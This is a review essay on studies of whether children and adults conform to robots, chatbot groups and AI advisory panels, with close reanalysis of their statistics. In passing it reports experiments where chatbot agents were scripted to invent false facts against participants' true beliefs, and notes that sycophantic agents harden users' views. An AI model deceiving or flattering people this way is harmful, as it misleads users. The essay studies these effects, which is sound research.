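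Other experiments test which informant children prefer. Baumann, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *People Do Not Always Know Best*, let Canadian preschoolers choose between a competent robot and an incompetent human. Huang (2023), in *Preschoolers and competent robot*, reports that five-year-olds preferred to learn from the robot, while three-year-olds had no preference. Results were similar for a truck-shaped robot and a humanoid one. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, again found that five-year-olds favoured accurate robots, even ones that showed few signs of agency, while three-year-olds hesitated.

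In experiments with 102 three-year-olds, however, Brink and Wellman (2018) found that even children this young trusted an accurate robot over an inaccurate one (*A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots*). Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, found that Singaporean children aged 3 to 5 trusted accurate robots about as much as accurate humans. The younger children were more forgiving of inaccurate humans than of inaccurate robots.

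Children may even prefer a robot's information to a human's when both have been reliable. Stower, Kappas and Sommer found this preference when they showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 videos of a robot and a human naming objects. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* adds that the preference was strongest among the younger children and that older ones increasingly preferred the human.

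These results don't fit a simple rule that younger people trust robots more. Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, had 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults play a word-guessing game with a human or robot partner that gave a run of correct answers and then a run of wrong ones. The older children trusted their partner less than younger children and adults did, and became more sceptical still after errors. The Naos were wrong on two thirds of the trials, so one might have expected children of about seven or older to stop listening to them. Either agreement among three robots outweighed their mistakes, or many children were too unsure of the lines to notice the mistakes.

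### Older children and teenagers

In *Who will you imitate?* (Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues, 2025), 72 pupils aged 9 to 14 played a miming game in groups of four, led by a single Nao robot that performed some gestures oddly. For "fly", for example, it held its arms out stiffly and tilted like a glider instead of flapping. The children mostly ignored these versions and copied one another. They were more likely to copy the robot when the children who moved first had copied it.

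The human group outnumbered the robot in this experiment, so it provides little evidence about machine majorities. It does suggest that a robot's influence on a child depends on what the other children do, even when the robot is officially in charge. These pupils were also learning to program a Nao as part of a project, which may have made the robot less impressive to them.

In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) had a single robot argue with 22 students whose average age was 16.5. Each student worked with a Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, on a geometry problem that used material from their course. After the student had produced evidence for the correct solution, the robot insisted that one angle was four times another, when it was only twice as large. Three students agreed at once, eleven gave in after a debate in which the robot could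 make up to six arguments, and eight held out.

Fourteen of 22 students abandoned a correct answer in a subject they had just studied, but most did so only after hearing arguments, so this was persuasion more than conformity. The experiment had no group that faced a human partner or a robot that disagreed without arguing. González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest that adolescents may fall between children and adults in how readily they conform, but their design cannot test that.

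### Classrooms, therapy and toys

In a classroom, the clearest risk is that several machines announce the same wrong answer before a child has given hers. Teachers could reduce this risk by having pupils write down their answers first, which Deutsch and Gerard found sharply reduced conformity among adults. Privacy may also help, since four-year-olds in Haun and Tomasello's experiment resisted their peers more when they answered privately by pointing silently. Nobody in Vollmer and colleagues' experiment answered in private, so it is unclear how much either remedy would reduce conformity to robots.

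Vollmer and colleagues also see possible benefits in healthcare and education, where a child might follow good advice more readily if several robots gave it. However, their participants were ordinary schoolchildren who met the robots once, and nobody checked whether the children believed the wrong answers afterwards. This matters for therapy, because a child who agrees only while the robots are present has not changed her mind or her habits.

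Most toys come one at a time, so the line experiment applies to them only indirectly. The doll experiment gives some reassurance about simple toys, since children happily disobeyed Cayla, but she had few recorded phrases and did not argue back. Toys built on generative AI can hold a conversation. A Cambridge team observed children up to the age of five playing with one of them, a cuddly toy called Gabbo. CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026) reports that such toys could support language development, but that they misunderstood children and reacted inappropriately to their emotions. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* recommends tighter regulation and safety marks. Those recommendations are based on concerns about children's psychological safety, not on evidence that the toys make children conform.

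Manufacturers could make such toys more persuasive by telling children that the toys think or have feelings. *The Minds That Matter*, a set of experiments from 2025, found that robots the experimenter described as having some kind of mind came across as better sources of information than a control robot.

The evidence on unanimous groups of robots comes from children aged 7 to 9. Preschoolers yield readily to their peers, but their caution towards inaccurate robots might keep them from yielding to a robot group. Teenagers may resist a group's answers when no reasons are given and still yield to arguments. An experimenter could test a wide range of ages with mismatched picture books like Haun and Tomasello's. Some children would sit with three robots and others with three classmates. The classmates would answer honestly from their own books, so no child would have to pretend.

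## Do people change their opinions when several chatbots disagree with them?

Chatbots usually argue for their answers, unlike the robots in the line and card experiments, and even a single chatbot can influence what people think. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 83 people talked with chatbots that took a side on a topic, then discussed the topic with another person. The chatbots changed participants' stances and how they communicated in the later conversation.

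### The same arguments from one, three or five agents

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether several chatbots influence people more than a single chatbot making the same case. They had 93 adults discuss whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads and whether violent video games contribute to violence among young people. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one, three or five agents and told participants that the agents were AI. The agents agreed with the participant on one issue and disagreed on the other.

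The researchers wrote the arguments in advance. Either one agent presented all of them, or three or five agents took turns. GPT-4 wrote only short replies to what the participant said. Another agent, the host, introduced the issues and invited everyone to speak. Participants answered five questions about each issue on a six-point scale before the first conversation and again after the second.

When three agents disagreed with participants, the participants' opinions moved towards the agents' by 0.509 points on average, or about one step on every second question. With a single agent, opinions moved 0.161 points away from the agent's, a change small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the two groups is 0.67 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.1 calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. Participants who faced five agents did not shift reliably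 more than those who faced one.

The participants' own accounts differ a little. On the issue where the agents disagreed with them, 18% of participants with one agent described some change of opinion, compared with 29% with three and 37% with five. The share who found the opposing arguments convincing showed no trend (32%, 27% and 36%), which makes sense because everyone had read the same arguments.

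### How solid is the effect of three agents?

When Song and colleagues analysed the two issues separately, the number of agents had an effect for video games but no detectable effect for self-driving cars (p = 0.92). Nothing in the study's design explains this difference.

The researchers also tested for changes of opinion four times, once for each issue and once each for agreeing and disagreeing agents, so they split the same answers in two ways. Their statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.02 for video games and 0.03 for disagreeing agents. The usual correction for four tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, which neither result would meet. The effect may well be real, but the study needs repeating with more than about 30 people in each group.

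Even if the result holds up, the number of agents may not be the cause. The host sometimes announced who agreed with whom. One participant recalled a message like "Bella, Cody and Nathan all agree", and another wrote that the host had emphasized the agents' agreement while the participant was "kind of the odd one out". The agents also praised one another's points. A single agent had no other agents to agree with or praise. Participants with three or five agents therefore faced more voices and were also repeatedly reminded that they were alone in their view. Asch had been careful to avoid such reminders.

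Song and colleagues conclude that groups of agents can influence people much as human groups do. But they did not test a human group, so they could not check whether three people with the same script would have changed participants' opinions more or less than the agents did.

### Did five agents provoke resistance?

Participants reported more pressure to agree with five agents than with one. On a seven-point scale, the average for self-driving cars was 3.83 with five agents and 3.13 with one, and for video games it was 3.72 and 2.92. All four averages are below the midpoint, so the pressure was mild. In written answers, one person with a single agent mentioned feeling pressure, as did four people with three agents and six with five, including one who compared the agents to a high-school clique.

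Song and colleagues use reactance to explain why five agents exerted more pressure than one but did not change opinions more. Reactance means resisting a message because it feels like a threat to one's freedom to choose. On this account, three agents were persuasive, but participants felt that five were ganging up on them and resisted. NUS Computing's *When AI Talks in Groups*, an article from the researchers' own university, also presents reactance as part of what the study explored. But the experiment did not measure reactance, and the researchers say future work should.

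Their data give the idea little support. If five agents had crossed a threshold that three had not, people should have felt more pressure from five. When the agents disagreed with them, participants rated the pressure at 3.85 with three agents and at 3.75 or 3.80 with five. (The paper prints the same pair of averages for agreement and disagreement, probably a copying error, but the averages for each issue leave only these two possibilities.) Reactance should also have made the shift smaller with five agents than with three, but the researchers report no reliable difference between the two groups. One comparison reached significance and another did not, which can easily happen by chance when the true effects are equal.

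The people who met five agents were also younger, averaging 32 years old, compared with 38 or 39 in the other groups. Among them, younger participants reported more pressure about self-driving cars, by about 0.035 points for each year of age. If that relationship held generally, the age gap would account for about a third of the extra pressure that five agents seemed to exert on that issue.

### When the agents agree with the user

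Agents that take the user's side can make their opinion more extreme. Song and colleagues measured this polarisation as the change in an opinion's distance from 3.5, the neutral point of the scale. A move from 4.5 to 5 and a move from 2.5 to 2 both count as an increase of 0.5.

Opinions became more extreme by 0.580 points with five agreeing agents and by 0.132 with three. This difference is statistically stronger than the result for disagreement and would remain significant after correction for four tests. With one agent, opinions shifted by 0.252 points, which was not reliably different from the shift with three or five. If agreement had a greater effect with more agents, three should have polarised people more than one did, but the average shift was smaller with three.

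The safest reading is that people's views hardened after they talked to agents that shared them. It is unclear how much the number of agents contributed, since a single sycophantic chatbot might produce most of the same effect. Nobody in the experiment discussed an issue without agents, so some of the hardening could also come from spending ten minutes defending an opinion.

### Opinions about paintings

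The same team found a clearer effect of five agents in a workshop paper, *The More, the Stronger?* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025). Participants discussed two paintings with either one or five agents, and their opinions moved significantly further towards the five agents than towards the single agent.

People might give way more easily on a painting than on self-driving cars, because they are less likely to have an opinion of it already. Song and colleagues say the size of the effect may depend on people's prior beliefs, how closely their tastes match the agents', and whether the agents' comments seem inauthentic. The experiment used only one or five agents, so it can't show whether three would have been enough.

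### Three agents that don't always agree

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, varied how many agents opposed the user in a group of fixed size. They put each of 127 adults from the UK and the US in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. In the majority condition, all three agents argued against the participant's initial view throughout. In the minority condition, one agent opposed it and two supported it. A third condition, spreading dissent, began like the minority condition, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

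Each participant discussed one question of value, such as whether restaurant customers must always leave a tip, and one factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family". Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, before the chat and after each of four rounds.

On the factual statements, people changed their answers the most when they faced three opponents. Their final answers were an average of 39 points from their initial ones, compared with 28 points with a lone dissenter and 24 with spreading dissent. The difference between three opponents and spreading dissent was large, at about one standard deviation (g = 1.04). The difference between three opponents and a lone dissenter was smaller (g = 0.75).

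These figures are absolute changes, which ignore direction, so they do not show that people moved towards the agents. The average can be large even when people move in opposite directions and there is no net shift. Suppose two people both start at +20 and the agents argue for the negative side. One ends at −20 and the other, annoyed, ends at +50. They have moved 40 and 30 points, an average absolute change of 35, but their average opinion has moved only 5 points towards the agents.

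Signed changes keep the direction, and on that measure the three conditions did not differ reliably on either type of question. The two measures together also show how much of the movement went each way. If people moved 39.5 points in total and 16.2 points towards the opposing view on balance, then the movement towards that view was (39.5 + 16.2) / 2, or about 28 points, and the movement away from it was (39.5 − 16.2) / 2, or about 12. The same sum for each condition, using the averages for factual statements after the last round, gives:

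| Condition | Total movement | Net movement towards the opposing view | Movement towards it | Movement away from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents opposed | 39.5 | 16.2 | 27.8 | 11.6 |
| One opposed, two supported | 28.5 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 7.4 |
| Dissent spread from one to three | 24.2 | 8.4 | 16.3 | 7.9 |

Three opponents produced about 7 more points of movement towards the opposing view than a lone dissenter did, but also about 4 more points of movement away from it. The net advantage was only 2.5 points on a 100-point range, with a 95% interval from about −8 to 13. Three unanimous agents may therefore have been anywhere from slightly less to considerably more persuasive than one outnumbered agent.

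### Reasons to be careful with the comparison

For the first two rounds, the minority and spreading-dissent conditions were identical, with one opponent and two supporters, so any difference between them at that point indicates how precise the experiment's results are. After the second round, people in the minority condition had moved 13 points towards the dissenter on the factual statements, while people in the spreading-dissent condition had not moved on balance. That gap is larger than any gap in net movement between the conditions at the end. The headline figure of 1.04 also looks too large, because people in the spreading-dissent condition were changing their answers less than the others before any agent had switched sides.

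In the last two rounds, as their supporters defected, those people moved about 9 points towards the growing majority. People with a constant lone dissenter moved less than one point further over the same rounds. This pattern would be expected if visible defections are persuasive, but Lee and Lee found no reliable effects of time on signed change.

Some of the net movement would probably have occurred without any persuasion. Someone who starts at +40 has 90 points of room towards the opposing view and only 10 away from it, so if she became less sure or moved the slider carelessly, her answer would tend to move towards that view. A control group that answered five times without any agents would have shown how large this drift is.

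In Lee and Lee's study, unlike Song and colleagues', participants who faced more opponents also read more opposing arguments. The researchers instructed each agent to add a distinct reason, so participants in the majority condition read objections from three agents, while those in the minority condition read objections from one and support from two. The majority's extra influence could therefore come from its extra arguments.

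Finally, the agents opposed whatever the participant believed. They had instructions to invent a plausible fact against any true statement she had correctly accepted, and they argued for the truth when she was wrong. Moving towards the group was therefore a mistake for some participants and a correction for others, and the published comparisons combine the two. Studies of AI panels on prediction tasks, where researchers score each answer, can better show whether people follow machines that are wrong.

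### Questions of value

On the value questions, participants ended 15 or 16 points from their starting position whether they had faced three opponents, one opponent or a growing number. Only about one in ten ever switched between support and opposition, compared with 46% of those who faced three opponents on a factual statement.

The agents argued differently about facts and values, so it is hard to conclude that people defer to machines on facts but make up their own minds on values. On facts the agents cited evidence, while on values they appealed to social approval, shared values and the risk to one's reputation. These appeals may have been weak, since many people would find it odd for a chatbot to warn them that others will think less of them for disliking online meetings.

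The result does not contradict Song and colleagues' finding either. In the majority condition, opinions on value questions moved 5 points towards the agents on balance, while in the other two conditions they moved 2 points away from the dissenter. The difference is about 7 points, but the data are compatible with anything from −4 to 18. Song and colleagues' gap of 0.67 on a scale five points wide would be about 13 points here, within that range.

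### What people made of unanimous agents

Lee and Lee also measured conversion, meaning a change in what people actually believe. The psychologist Serge Moscovici had argued that majorities produce outward agreement, while a persistent minority makes people think again and may change their minds more deeply, though later. After each discussion, participants rated how far social pressure had made them answer against their true belief (compliance) and how far their actual belief had changed (conversion). Neither rating differed reliably between conditions. On the factual statements, compliance averaged 2.5 out of 7 with three opponents and 2.4 with one, while conversion averaged 4.7 with three and 4.9 with one.

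The lone dissenter's influence was not delayed, either, since 11.8 points of the 13.7-point net shift in that condition came in the first round. Lee and Lee nonetheless suggest that dissent may prompt slower and deeper reflection, citing participants who wrote that the dissenting agent had made them recheck their reasoning. The experiment lasted half an hour and had no later follow-up, so it could show little about lasting changes of opinion.

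Participants rated the agents in the minority condition as more trustworthy and competent than those in the majority condition. This may be because people prefer groups that mostly agree with them, rather than because they respect dissent. Two of the three agents in the minority condition agreed with the participant, and participants rated the dissenter slightly lower than the other two.

*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a workshop paper on the same 127 people, sorts their written comments into three patterns. Some participants checked the agents' claims and became more convinced of their first view. Others moved towards the agents' view, often because they had started out unsure and found the information credible. A third group wavered. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated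 pressure and reported resisting it. These comments are more direct evidence of reactance than Song and colleagues had, although they are explanations people gave afterwards.

All three agents ran on the same model and argued for positions that the researchers had assigned, so none was independent. Some participants still treated the dissenter as the only independent voice and dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men". In the majority condition, some people correctly suspected a script.

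One participant in the majority condition wrote, "All AIs aligned with what I already thought", although all three agents were supposed to argue the opposite. The participant may have misread the chat or forgotten their earlier opinion, or the agents may have failed to follow their instructions. A check on whether participants had noticed the disagreement would have shown which explanation was correct.

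In every condition, people became more confident in the answer they ended up with, even when every agent had contradicted them. On the factual statements, confidence rose by 14 points among people with a lone dissenter, 22 among those who faced three opponents, and 28 among those who watched dissent spread. Only the difference between the 14-point and 28-point increases was reliable.

### Watching another AI give in

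A machine can also influence a person by appearing to be persuaded itself. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had one agent try to persuade 480 Japanese adults to eat more regular or better-balanced meals. In three of the four conditions, a second agent, Yuu, joined the participant as another target of the persuasion. GPT-4.1 generated both agents' messages.

Yuu began by raising doubts. In two conditions, it agreed with the persuader in the third of five turns, and in one of these it had first made friendly small talk with the participant. In another condition, it made the same small talk but never agreed. The remaining participants talked only with the persuader. Each condition had 120 people.

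In the two conditions with small talk, which differed only in whether Yuu gave in, attitudes improved by 0.625 points more on a five-point scale when it did (p < 0.001). When Yuu gave in, prior small talk added 0.425 points to the improvement. People whose companion did not give in changed 0.358 points less than people who had no companion.

We can calculate the comparison implied by the title from these three differences. With small talk, the persuaded Yuu condition scored 0.267 points higher than the condition with no companion (0.625 − 0.358). Without small talk, it scored 0.158 points lower. Neither difference was significant. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that a sceptical AI companion makes people harder to persuade, but much weaker evidence that a persuaded one makes them easier to persuade.

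The ratings for individual turns fit this reading. In the first two turns, while Yuu was objecting, participants' acceptance was lower than that of people who faced the persuader alone. It jumped in the third turn, when Yuu gave in, but part of that jump may simply reflect the end of Yuu's objections. Participants also made these ratings after the whole conversation and had earlier practised judging whether an agent had accepted persuasion, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers expected.

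Once Yuu gives in, the participant faces two machines that agree, which is a very small majority. Until then, the participant has an ally, somewhat like the dissenter in Asch's groups. But Asch's dissenter only named a line, while Yuu gave counterarguments, so a participant who stayed unconvinced may have been following Yuu's example or may have found its objections sensible.

The size of the overall attitude change means little, because participants answered different questions before and after the conversation. Beforehand, they reported how often they ate three meals a day or whether they considered nutritional balance. Afterwards, they reported how often they would like to eat three meals a day or whether they would like to consider balance in future. Most people intend to eat better than they do, so scores could have risen even if the conversation had no effect. Comparisons between conditions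 are still fair, because everyone got the same two sets of questions. The study did not measure what participants ate afterwards.

### Pressure or evidence?

Song and colleagues conclude that groups of agents exert normative influence (pressure to fit in) but not informational influence (persuasion through evidence). Participants felt more pressure from several agents than from one, but did not report being more persuaded. The researchers suggest that people see several AI agents as one system repeating itself, so their agreement adds pressure but not credibility. Lee and Lee's results seem to point the other way. The majority mattered mainly for factual statements, where people have something to learn, and made little difference on questions of value. People also did not report more compliance when the agents were unanimous.

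The designs may explain much of this disagreement. Song and colleagues gave everyone the same arguments, and a host drew attention to the participant's isolation, so extra agents could add little except pressure, which is the kind of influence they found. Lee and Lee found that people were influenced by the arguments themselves, but their majority gave more arguments as well as having more members, and on factual statements those arguments cited evidence.

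Song and colleagues' questionnaire also does not separate informational from normative influence cleanly. One of its two items on informational influence asked whether the agents' opinion had influenced the participant's decision, and someone who had given in to pressure could also agree with that. One of the two items on normative influence asked whether participants had accepted the agents' opinion without being persuaded, which is closer to the definition of compliance.

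In the Japanese experiment, small talk with Yuu increased the change in attitudes but did not make the persuader seem more persuasive. Participants may therefore have gone along partly because they had come to like Yuu, which would be normative influence. But the small talk was about whichever of exercise, sleep or cleaning the participant had rated lowest, and talking about one bad habit might make people more willing to change another, whether or not they liked Yuu.

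The timing of Song and colleagues' final questions complicates their conclusion. Participants gave their last opinions in a survey after both conversations had finished, when no agent was there to approve or disapprove. People who had agreed only to fit in could then have gone back to their original view, yet the shift towards the three agents remained. Perhaps the normative pressure had led some participants to reconsider the arguments and change their minds, at least for a few minutes.

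## Do people follow a panel of AI advisers, and should they?

Prediction tasks have right answers, unlike questions about video games or tipping, so researchers can check whether people were wise to follow an AI adviser. They usually use the judge-advisor procedure, which psychologists developed to study advice between people. The person (the "judge") answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer.

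Counting how often final answers match the AI's is misleading, because many people would have given the same answer anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adds that people who accept everything an accurate system suggests are merely complying, even if they perform well. The measures in He, Kuiper and Gadiraju's *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore focus on cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice. The switch fraction is the share of these disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Relative AI reliance is how often people accept correct advice after first giving a wrong answer, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong.

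Suppose a woman makes 50 predictions and the adviser contradicts her on 20 of them. The adviser is right on 12 of the 20 and she is right on the other 8. She switches on 9 of the 12 and 2 of the 8, so her switch fraction is 11/20, or 55%. She accepts correct advice 75% of the time (9/12) and keeps a correct answer 75% of the time (6/8). Her overreliance, meaning how often she drops a correct answer for wrong advice, is 25% (2/8). The rates for accepting correct advice and keeping correct answers need to be read together, because someone who always gave way would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

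People tend to be stubborn with a single AI adviser. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, in which people diagnosed skin lesions, spotted deepfakes and predicted rearrests, among other tasks. When the AI correctly contradicted them, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. The AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements, so people would have been right about 62% of the time if they had always adopted its answer. They were actually right about 52% of the time (0.62 × 0.34 + 0.38 × 0.80). A panel of advisers might overcome some of this stubbornness, but it might also lead people to abandon more correct answers.

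### One, three or five advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested panels of AI advisers with 348 adults from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person made 50 predictions in one of three tasks. Some read short profiles of Americans from around 1994 and predicted whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. Others predicted whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. In the first of two studies, 260 people got advice from one, three or five AI advisers, with about 30 people for each combination of task and panel size.

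The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of questions about the profile. The researchers trained the trees on 500 cases and kept 30 to 36 that got exactly 35 of the 50 test cases right, so each adviser was 70% accurate. GPT-4o turned each tree's main reasons into a short explanation. People saw the advisers one after another and had to tick the features each had emphasised, to show they had read the advice. A larger panel therefore gave people more reasons as well as more votes, much as the majority did in Lee and Lee's group chats.

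Before seeing any advice, people were right 64% of the time on average. On the income task, final accuracy averaged 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median final accuracy was about 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. Panel size made no reliable difference to predictions of reoffending, and five advisers did not reliably beat one on any task.

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that small panels help and that larger ones bring no further benefit. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. With about 30 people per group, the improvement from one adviser to five on the dating task narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064), and they report no significant difference between three advisers and five.

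It is also unclear how much better the advice from five advisers was than the advice from three. If advisers that were each 70% accurate made their mistakes independently, the majority in a panel of three would be right 78% of the time, and the majority in a panel of five 84%. If they tended to make the same mistakes, the fourth and fifth advisers would add less, no matter how sensibly people used the advice.

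Panel size also had little effect on how often people switched their answers. On the income task, the switch fraction was 54% with one adviser, 64% with three and 60% with five. None of the differences was reliable on any task.

### Unanimous and divided panels

Agreement among the advisers did matter. On the income task with three advisers, people who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer in 84% of cases when the panel was unanimous and 44% when one adviser dissented. They accepted correct advice 90% of the time from a unanimous panel and 46% from a split one. But when the majority was wrong, people who had the correct answer kept it only 21% of the time against a unanimous panel, compared with 60% against a split one.

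The pattern was similar on the other two tasks, although people switched less often. For reoffending, they switched in 56% of unanimous cases and 28% of split ones. For dating, the figures were 63% and 35%.

With five advisers, the majority could be unanimous (5–0), strong (4–1) or narrow (3–2):

| Task | Vote | Switched to the majority's answer | Accepted correct advice | Kept a correct answer |
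|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5–0 | 88% | 99% | 20% |
| Income | 4–1 | 74% | 80% | 51% |
| Income | 3–2 | 30% | 31% | 68% |
| Reoffending | 5–0 | 67% | 68% | 58% |
| Reoffending | 4–1 | 38% | 35% | 50% |
| Reoffending | 3–2 | 21% | 22% | 84% |
| Dating | 5–0 | 65% | 63% | 44% |
| Dating | 4–1 | 42% | 43% | 62% |
| Dating | 3–2 | 28% | 24% | 67% |

A single dissenter reliably reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks. On the income task, the drop from 88% to 74% could be due to chance.

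The last column is much less certain than the others, because few people with a correct answer faced a wrong panel of each kind. The standard deviation is 0.53 for both the 50% for reoffending and the 44% for dating, and percentages can vary that much only if they come from at most ten people. The only reliable difference in this column is between the 5–0 and 3–2 panels on the income task.

Advice improved people's accuracy on all three tasks when the panel split 4–1, but on none when it split 3–2. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that nearly even splits confused people. After a 3–2 vote, people became less confident about income and reoffending, whereas unanimous advice made them more confident on every task. But a 3–2 majority may also have been right less often, which would have made its advice less useful.

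### When is it reasonable to give way?

People don't know whether their answer is correct when they decide whether to keep it, so keeping only 21% of correct answers isn't necessarily a failure of judgement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends comparing people with an ideal reasoner who makes the best possible use of both the person's prediction and the AI's.

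Take a person who is right 64% of the time and disagrees with three unanimous advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Assume that the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand and that her mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Either all three advisers are right and she is wrong, or she is right and all three are wrong. If the advisers also make their mistakes independently of one another, the chances are:

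advisers right, person wrong: 0.70³ × 0.36 = 0.123

advisers wrong, person right: 0.30³ × 0.64 = 0.017

The probability that the panel is right is therefore 0.123 / (0.123 + 0.017), or about 0.88.

If the advisers are copies of one another, three votes are worth only one:

advisers right, person wrong: 0.70 × 0.36 = 0.252

advisers wrong, person right: 0.30 × 0.64 = 0.192

Now the panel is right with a probability of only 0.252 / (0.252 + 0.192), or about 0.57.

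If she knows nothing else about the case, she should switch whether the three advisers are independent or copies, since a unanimous panel is more likely to be right than wrong either way. Otherwise, she should keep her answer only if she is more than 93% sure of it when the advisers are independent, or more than 70% sure when they are copies. If she is 80% sure, she should therefore switch in the first case and keep her answer in the second, but she cannot tell which case she is in by counting votes.

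The same reasoning applies to divided panels. When advisers are equally accurate and independent, each dissenter cancels out one member of the majority, so only the margin matters. A single adviser, a 2–1 panel and a 3–2 panel all have a margin of one, so they should be equally persuasive, at 0.57. A 3–0 panel and a 4–1 panel both have a margin of three, which gives 0.88. A 5–0 panel has a margin of five, which gives 0.97.

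Tsuchiya and Baba's participants switched less often when the advisers disagreed, even when the majority's margin was the same. On the income task, where the margin was one, they switched 54% of the time for a single adviser, 44% for a 2–1 majority and 30% for a 3–2 majority. The order was the same on the other two tasks. With a margin of three, a 4–1 majority moved people less than a 3–0 panel did on every task (38% against 56% for reoffending, for example). The researchers did not test these differences, which come from different people and different cases. Still, the pattern suggests that people respond to dissent itself as well as to the margin, as Asch's students did when one group member broke with the rest.

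### How often were the unanimous panels right?

The trees' mistakes were far from independent. Three independent advisers with 70% accuracy would all agree in 37% of cases (0.70³ + 0.30³). On the income task, 97% of final answers matched the majority's when the panel was unanimous, 73% when it was split and 89% overall. Because 89% is two thirds of the way from 73% to 97%, we can estimate that the panel was unanimous in about two thirds of cases. The same calculation gives about 62% for reoffending and 54% for dating.

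On the income task, unanimous advice from three advisers did not reliably improve accuracy, even though people adopted it in 84% of disagreements. The mistakes it corrected and the mistakes it caused must therefore have roughly cancelled out. Let q be the share of disagreements in which the unanimous panel was right. People accepted correct advice 90% of the time and gave in to wrong advice 79% of the time, so the two effects balance when

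0.90 × q = 0.79 × (1 − q)

which gives q = 0.47. When a unanimous panel contradicted someone about income, it was right only about half the time, which is worse than even the calculation for copies predicts. The likely reason is that people were already very accurate on the income cases where the advisers agreed. The average of 64%, which covers every case on all three tasks, understates how good their own judgement was on these.

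Unanimous advice did improve accuracy on the other two tasks, so those panels must have been right in more than half of the disagreements. Yet people switched their answers less often on those two tasks than on the one where switching helped them least.

The 47% estimate is rough because it combines averages of individual percentages, and each person probably disagreed with a unanimous panel on only about half a dozen income cases. But people's accuracy after such disagreements was 57%, which also suggests that unanimous panels were right only about half the time.

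### Agreement or easy cases?

Tsuchiya and Baba drew the trees at random and recorded which cases turned out to be unanimous, so they did not control when the advisers agreed. Trees are more likely to agree when the profile is clear-cut. A person who has misread such a profile may notice the mistake on a second look and switch regardless of the panel's vote. Some of the difference between unanimous and split panels could therefore come from the cases themselves.

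Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, avoided most of this problem. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. The model gave one verdict on each car from the photographs, one from the technical details and an overall one from both. Half the participants saw all three verdicts and half saw only the overall one. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the other two agreed. Everyone judged cars from the same pool, so easier cases could not explain any effect of seeing whether the verdicts agreed.

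When the photographs and details led to the same verdict, showing people this agreement made them more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. They followed correct advice 80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%, and rejected wrong advice 25.0% of the time, down from 37.5%. Overall accuracy on these cars still rose by about 4 percentage points, because the advice was right three times as often as it was wrong.

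Showing people that the verdicts disagreed had almost no effect. Either way, they followed correct advice 69% of the time and rejected wrong advice about 46% of the time.

Some evidence also suggests that the cases themselves matter. People who saw only the overall verdict could not react to disagreement among the hidden verdicts, yet 46.2% of them rejected wrong advice when those verdicts disagreed, compared with 37.5% when they agreed. Only eight cars of each kind came with wrong advice, so this difference may be due to chance.

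The participants had some reason to respond to agreement as they did, because outside the experiment agreement often does make advice more likely to be right, and nobody told them that it was uninformative here. However, all three verdicts came from the same model and could share its errors. The study also did not record people's first answers, so it cannot show how many changed their minds.

### Second opinions and teammates

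A second adviser who often disagrees can make people more sceptical without making them more accurate. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of them. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw another person's opinion of each review. They followed both wrong and correct AI advice less often than people who saw only the AI's opinion, and their accuracy did not improve. A second experiment, with 516 people, gave similar results whether participants believed the second opinion came from a person or from another AI.

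Some of the second opinions were bad. Some of the people who gave them disagreed with the AI on as many as 14 of the 20 reviews. The AI was wrong on only five, so these people were wrong on at least nine of those 14. An ideal reasoner would soon have learned to ignore such an adviser, but participants did not find out the correct answers as they went along.

Most participants cannot have read the reviews properly, either. Each review was at least 280 words long, yet half the participants in the first experiment finished everything in under three minutes, which leaves less than nine seconds per review. The study therefore mainly shows how people in a hurry use disagreement as a shortcut. Unlike in the car experiment, a second opinion that agreed with the AI did not make participants follow the AI more.

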